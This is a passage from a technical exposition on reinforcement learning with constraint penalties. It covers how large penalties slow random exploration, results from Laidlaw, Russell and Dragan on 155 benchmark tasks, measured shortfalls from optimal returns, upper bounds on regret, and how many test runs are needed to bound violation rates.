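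A larger penalty widens the range of returns as well as the gap to the shortcut. In the shortcut example, raising c from 1 to 10 roughly doubles that gap relative to the range, so a learner whose noise grows with the range needs about a quarter as many tries to reject the shortcut. But the range becomes 5.5 times as wide while the gap between walking and waiting for one move stays the same, so the learner needs 30 times as many tries to detect that smaller gap. Spreading the rewards over the whole route, as the linear program does, avoids this.

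These bounds are not very informative about early training. The remaining term in Chen and colleagues' bound is S × A × H⁴ times the larger of S and H, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For 12 states, 4 actions and 10 moves, this term is 5.76 million, before logarithms and constants. No run can lose more than 10, so the bound allows at least 576,000 runs of complete failure whatever the gaps are. The bounds also apply to agents that explore systematically and store a table of values, whereas most deep agents explore at random and use neural networks.

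### Over-caution under random exploration

A large penalty can leave a good policy optimal but make it hard to find by random exploration. Suppose an agent can stay out of a corridor and earn 0, or enter it and reach a goal worth 1 in two more moves. At each of these moves, one of its two actions is safe and the other ends the run with a penalty of c. However large c is, the best policy is to enter and take the safe action twice.

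An agent that acts at random after entering reaches the goal a quarter of the time, so its average return is (1 - 3c)/4, which is negative once c exceeds 1/3. If the agent plans its first move in the corridor and acts at random only on the second, the average is (1 - c)/2. This is negative once c exceeds 1, so the agent must then plan both moves before entering looks worthwhile. In a corridor of ten moves, a penalty of just 0.001 makes the average return from random play negative.

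Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found that this type of planning explains much of when deep agents succeed. They computed exact optimal policies for 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the best average outcome when all later actions are random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

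The effective horizon measures the difficulty of learning by combining the number of moves an agent has to plan with the number of random runs it needs to compare the results. The number of runs depends on a gap in value under random play, not on the optimal action gap. Raising a penalty can therefore widen the optimal action gap while narrowing or reversing the gap under random play, which guides early learning.

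They also tested 77 versions of grid tasks with extra rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged. The changes in training time predicted from the effective horizon correlated with the measured changes at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The effective horizon therefore gives some idea of how a change of reward will affect learning, but not a reliable forecast. The extra rewards were meant to speed up learning, so the tests do not measure the effect of large penalties directly.

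A Q-learning agent can stay overly cautious after an unlucky accident. Suppose it moves its estimate for a route a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. With c = 100, one accident lowers that estimate by about 10. A greedy agent then switches to another route and no longer collects the experience that would correct the estimate. If both routes have the same hazard, the agent's choice depends mostly on which one had the more recent accident, not on the 0.09 by which one is better. Occasional random moves correct the estimate, but slowly.

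Massiani and colleagues did not base their warning about poor exploration on measurements. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning was slower with large penalties, but they tested this on a single small grid.

### How far deep agents fall short of known optima

Measuring a shortfall exactly requires the optimal value, which most benchmarks cannot provide. The 155 tasks of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan are an exception, with 67 based on Atari games, 55 on the procedurally generated games of Procgen and 33 on the grid worlds of MiniGrid. The researchers shortened many of the games so that they could list every state. The resulting tasks last 10 to 200 moves and have up to tens of millions of states.

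Within 5 million training steps, PPO reached the optimal return in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. Neither algorithm reached it in 36 tasks. The test was lenient because each algorithm had two settings per task and the better one counted. Training also stopped at the first success, so a policy that would have become worse with more training still counted as optimal.

Some PPO agents earned the optimal return in almost all training runs but in none of the evaluation runs. Laidlaw and colleagues counted such agents as successful if more than half of their training runs in one batch were optimal. PPO samples its actions during training, but in evaluation the policy was rounded, meaning it always took the most likely action. Suppose an agent in the start cell waits with probability 0.4 and takes each of two equally good routes with probability 0.3. When it samples, it nearly always leaves within ten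 moves, so it can still earn the optimal return if there is time to spare. But waiting is its most likely action, so the rounded policy waits forever. A designer who rounds a policy to make it deterministic therefore has to measure the rounded policy, because the original may perform far better.

A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness to the same tasks by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time. PPO solved 96 of the 155 randomized tasks and DQN solved 76. A task counted as solved if the average return over 100 evaluation runs reached the exact optimum. Each agent had up to 500 evaluations, one every 10,000 steps, so a slightly suboptimal policy had many chances to pass by luck. For instance, if returns have a standard deviation of 1, a policy that is 0.1 below the optimum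 passes a single evaluation about 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent evaluations about 97% of the time.

Both studies record whether each agent reached the optimum, but not how far short those that failed fell. A failed agent may have lost 1% of the possible return or nearly all of it, so the counts cannot be used to estimate the ε needed to set a margin.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, measure how far learned policies fall short of the optimum. They first choose an optimal value function and the costs, then derive a system for which that function is correct. They use this method to build two families of test problems, a jointed robot arm and a vehicle with inertia, both with random disturbances. The table gives the mean loss of return as a multiple of the size of the optimal value.

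| Test | Best algorithm | Mean loss | 95% interval | Worst algorithm | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | TD3 | 58.5 | 35.7 to 86.4 | A2C | 2,360 |
| Arm, fixed start | PPO | 64.6 | 36.8 to 95.6 | TD3 | 1,530 |
| Vehicle | PPO | 15.8 | 4.6 to 30.7 | DDPG | 14,600 |

If the optimal cost is 10, the best algorithm on the arm with varied starts loses 585 on average. A margin chosen for an agent within a few per cent of the optimum would be far too small for this task. TD3 was the best algorithm in one test and the worst in another, so a shortfall measured on one task is a poor guide to the shortfall on another.

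The size of these losses depends partly on the tests. Costs grow with the square of the distance from the target, so a policy that lets the arm swing away can incur an almost unlimited cost. PPO and A2C also received much more training experience on the vehicle than the other algorithms, so the table is not a fair ranking of the algorithms. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute DDPG's poor results partly to its sensitivity to the scale of rewards, but they did not vary that scale separately.

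They also report that regret grew as the controls became stronger, although stronger controls improve the optimal policy. Their formula for regret compares the immediate rewards of the learned and optimal actions in the same state, so the state's contribution to the reward cancels and only the difference in control effort remains. The loss of return in the table is therefore the more useful measure.

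### Why a training curve is not enough

A flat return curve shows only that the agent has stopped improving, though designers often use it to judge training on ordinary tasks. In the shortcut example, an agent that has learned to wait forever has a flat curve at 0, while the safe path earns 0.81. Comparing several algorithms does not reveal the shortfall either, because they may all be far from the optimum. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that even a public collection of more than 25,000 tracked training runs supports only relative comparisons.

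*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes a practical estimator of how far a deep agent falls short of optimal. With any estimator, the returns that agents have achieved can only establish a lower bound on the shortfall. If one policy earns 0.5 and another earns 0.81, the first falls short by at least 0.31. To prove that the second is close to optimal, the designer needs an upper bound on what any policy could earn.

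Leaving out the loss term from the inequalities of Ratliff and colleagues gives such a bound. A function U then has to satisfy

U(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

for every action in every state. As before, U(s₀) is then at least the return of every policy, so the learned policy π loses at most U(s₀) - V^π(s₀). If the inequality fails by up to x in some states, adding x/(1-γ) to U(s₀) restores the bound. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 1.

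A neural network can represent U, but the designer then has to bound x over all states, including those missing from the training data. The agent's own value estimates can't be used instead because they don't guarantee a bound. DQN's estimates are often too high, but they can also be too low in places.

Simple facts about the task sometimes give a usable bound on a policy's shortfall. In the shortcut example, no route reaches the goal in fewer than two moves, so no policy can earn more than 0.9, and a policy that earns 0.81 falls short by at most 0.09. At c = 1 the policy margin is 0.91, so the policy is acceptable if it is deterministic. At c = 0.14 the margin is only 0.05, so the 0.09 bound is too loose to show whether the policy is acceptable.

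In random environments, the designer can simulate many runs, find the best possible return for each with hindsight, and take the average. No agent can do better on average, because it has to act before it knows what will happen. This upper bound may be loose. An agent that earns 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss cannot average more than 0.5, but with hindsight it would always earn 1.

If the aim is only to rule out violations, the designer doesn't need the optimal return and can instead bound the return of the best violating policy. A deterministic policy that earns more than every violating policy is acceptable by definition. At c = 1 the shortcut earns -0.1, so any deterministic policy with a higher return is acceptable, including one that waits forever. A large penalty lowers the return that a policy has to beat. It works well if every violating policy is sure to incur the penalty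 early, but poorly if some incur it rarely or late.

### Testing for violations

The designer can also run the trained policy and count violations. If the true violation rate per run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 - p)^n. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is 5%. So if 3,000 runs contain no violations, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. With no violations in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01% requires 30,000 runs and one in a million requires 3 million. One violation in 3,000 runs raises the limit to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

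This limit does not depend on the reward, the discount factor or the agent's shortfall, and it applies equally to early and late violations. By contrast, an ε/g limit of 0.1% requires a gap 1,000 times as large as ε and covers only the discounted number of violations. But a test applies to one fixed policy in one environment. If training continues, the greedy actions may soon change, so the designer has to test again.

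The runs must also be independent. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan note that the Atari games in several well-known evaluations start in one of only 30 states and are deterministic after that. A deterministic policy then has at most 30 different runs. Testing each of them once shows whether the policy ever violates the constraint from these starting states. Doing 3,000 runs would mostly repeat the same 30 and provide no evidence about other starting states.

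A clean test is weaker evidence of safety when the designer chooses among several policies. Suppose a designer tests 20 saved versions of an agent, each with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and deploys one that completes 3,000 runs without a violation. The chance that at least one version passes this test is 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designer has to test each version on about 6,000 runs.

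When the penalty is large, a test with no violations is also weak evidence about the policy's return. With c = 1,000, a violation rate of 0.1% lowers the true average return by 1, but the 3,000 runs may include no violations. The agent would then appear to earn 0.81 when its true average is -0.19. A larger penalty increases the number of runs the designer needs to show that a policy is near-optimal for the reward, but not the number needed to show that its violation rate is below a given level.

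Rare situations require a different test. If the agent reaches a hazard in one run in 10,000 and always violates the constraint there, it still has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. In a simulator, the designer can instead start the runs at the hazard. If 3,000 such runs are clean, the violation rate is below 0.1% per visit to the hazard, or about one in 10 million over all runs. This bound requires the simulated starts to resemble the agent's real arrivals at the hazard, for example in its speed and direction at the edge of a cliff.
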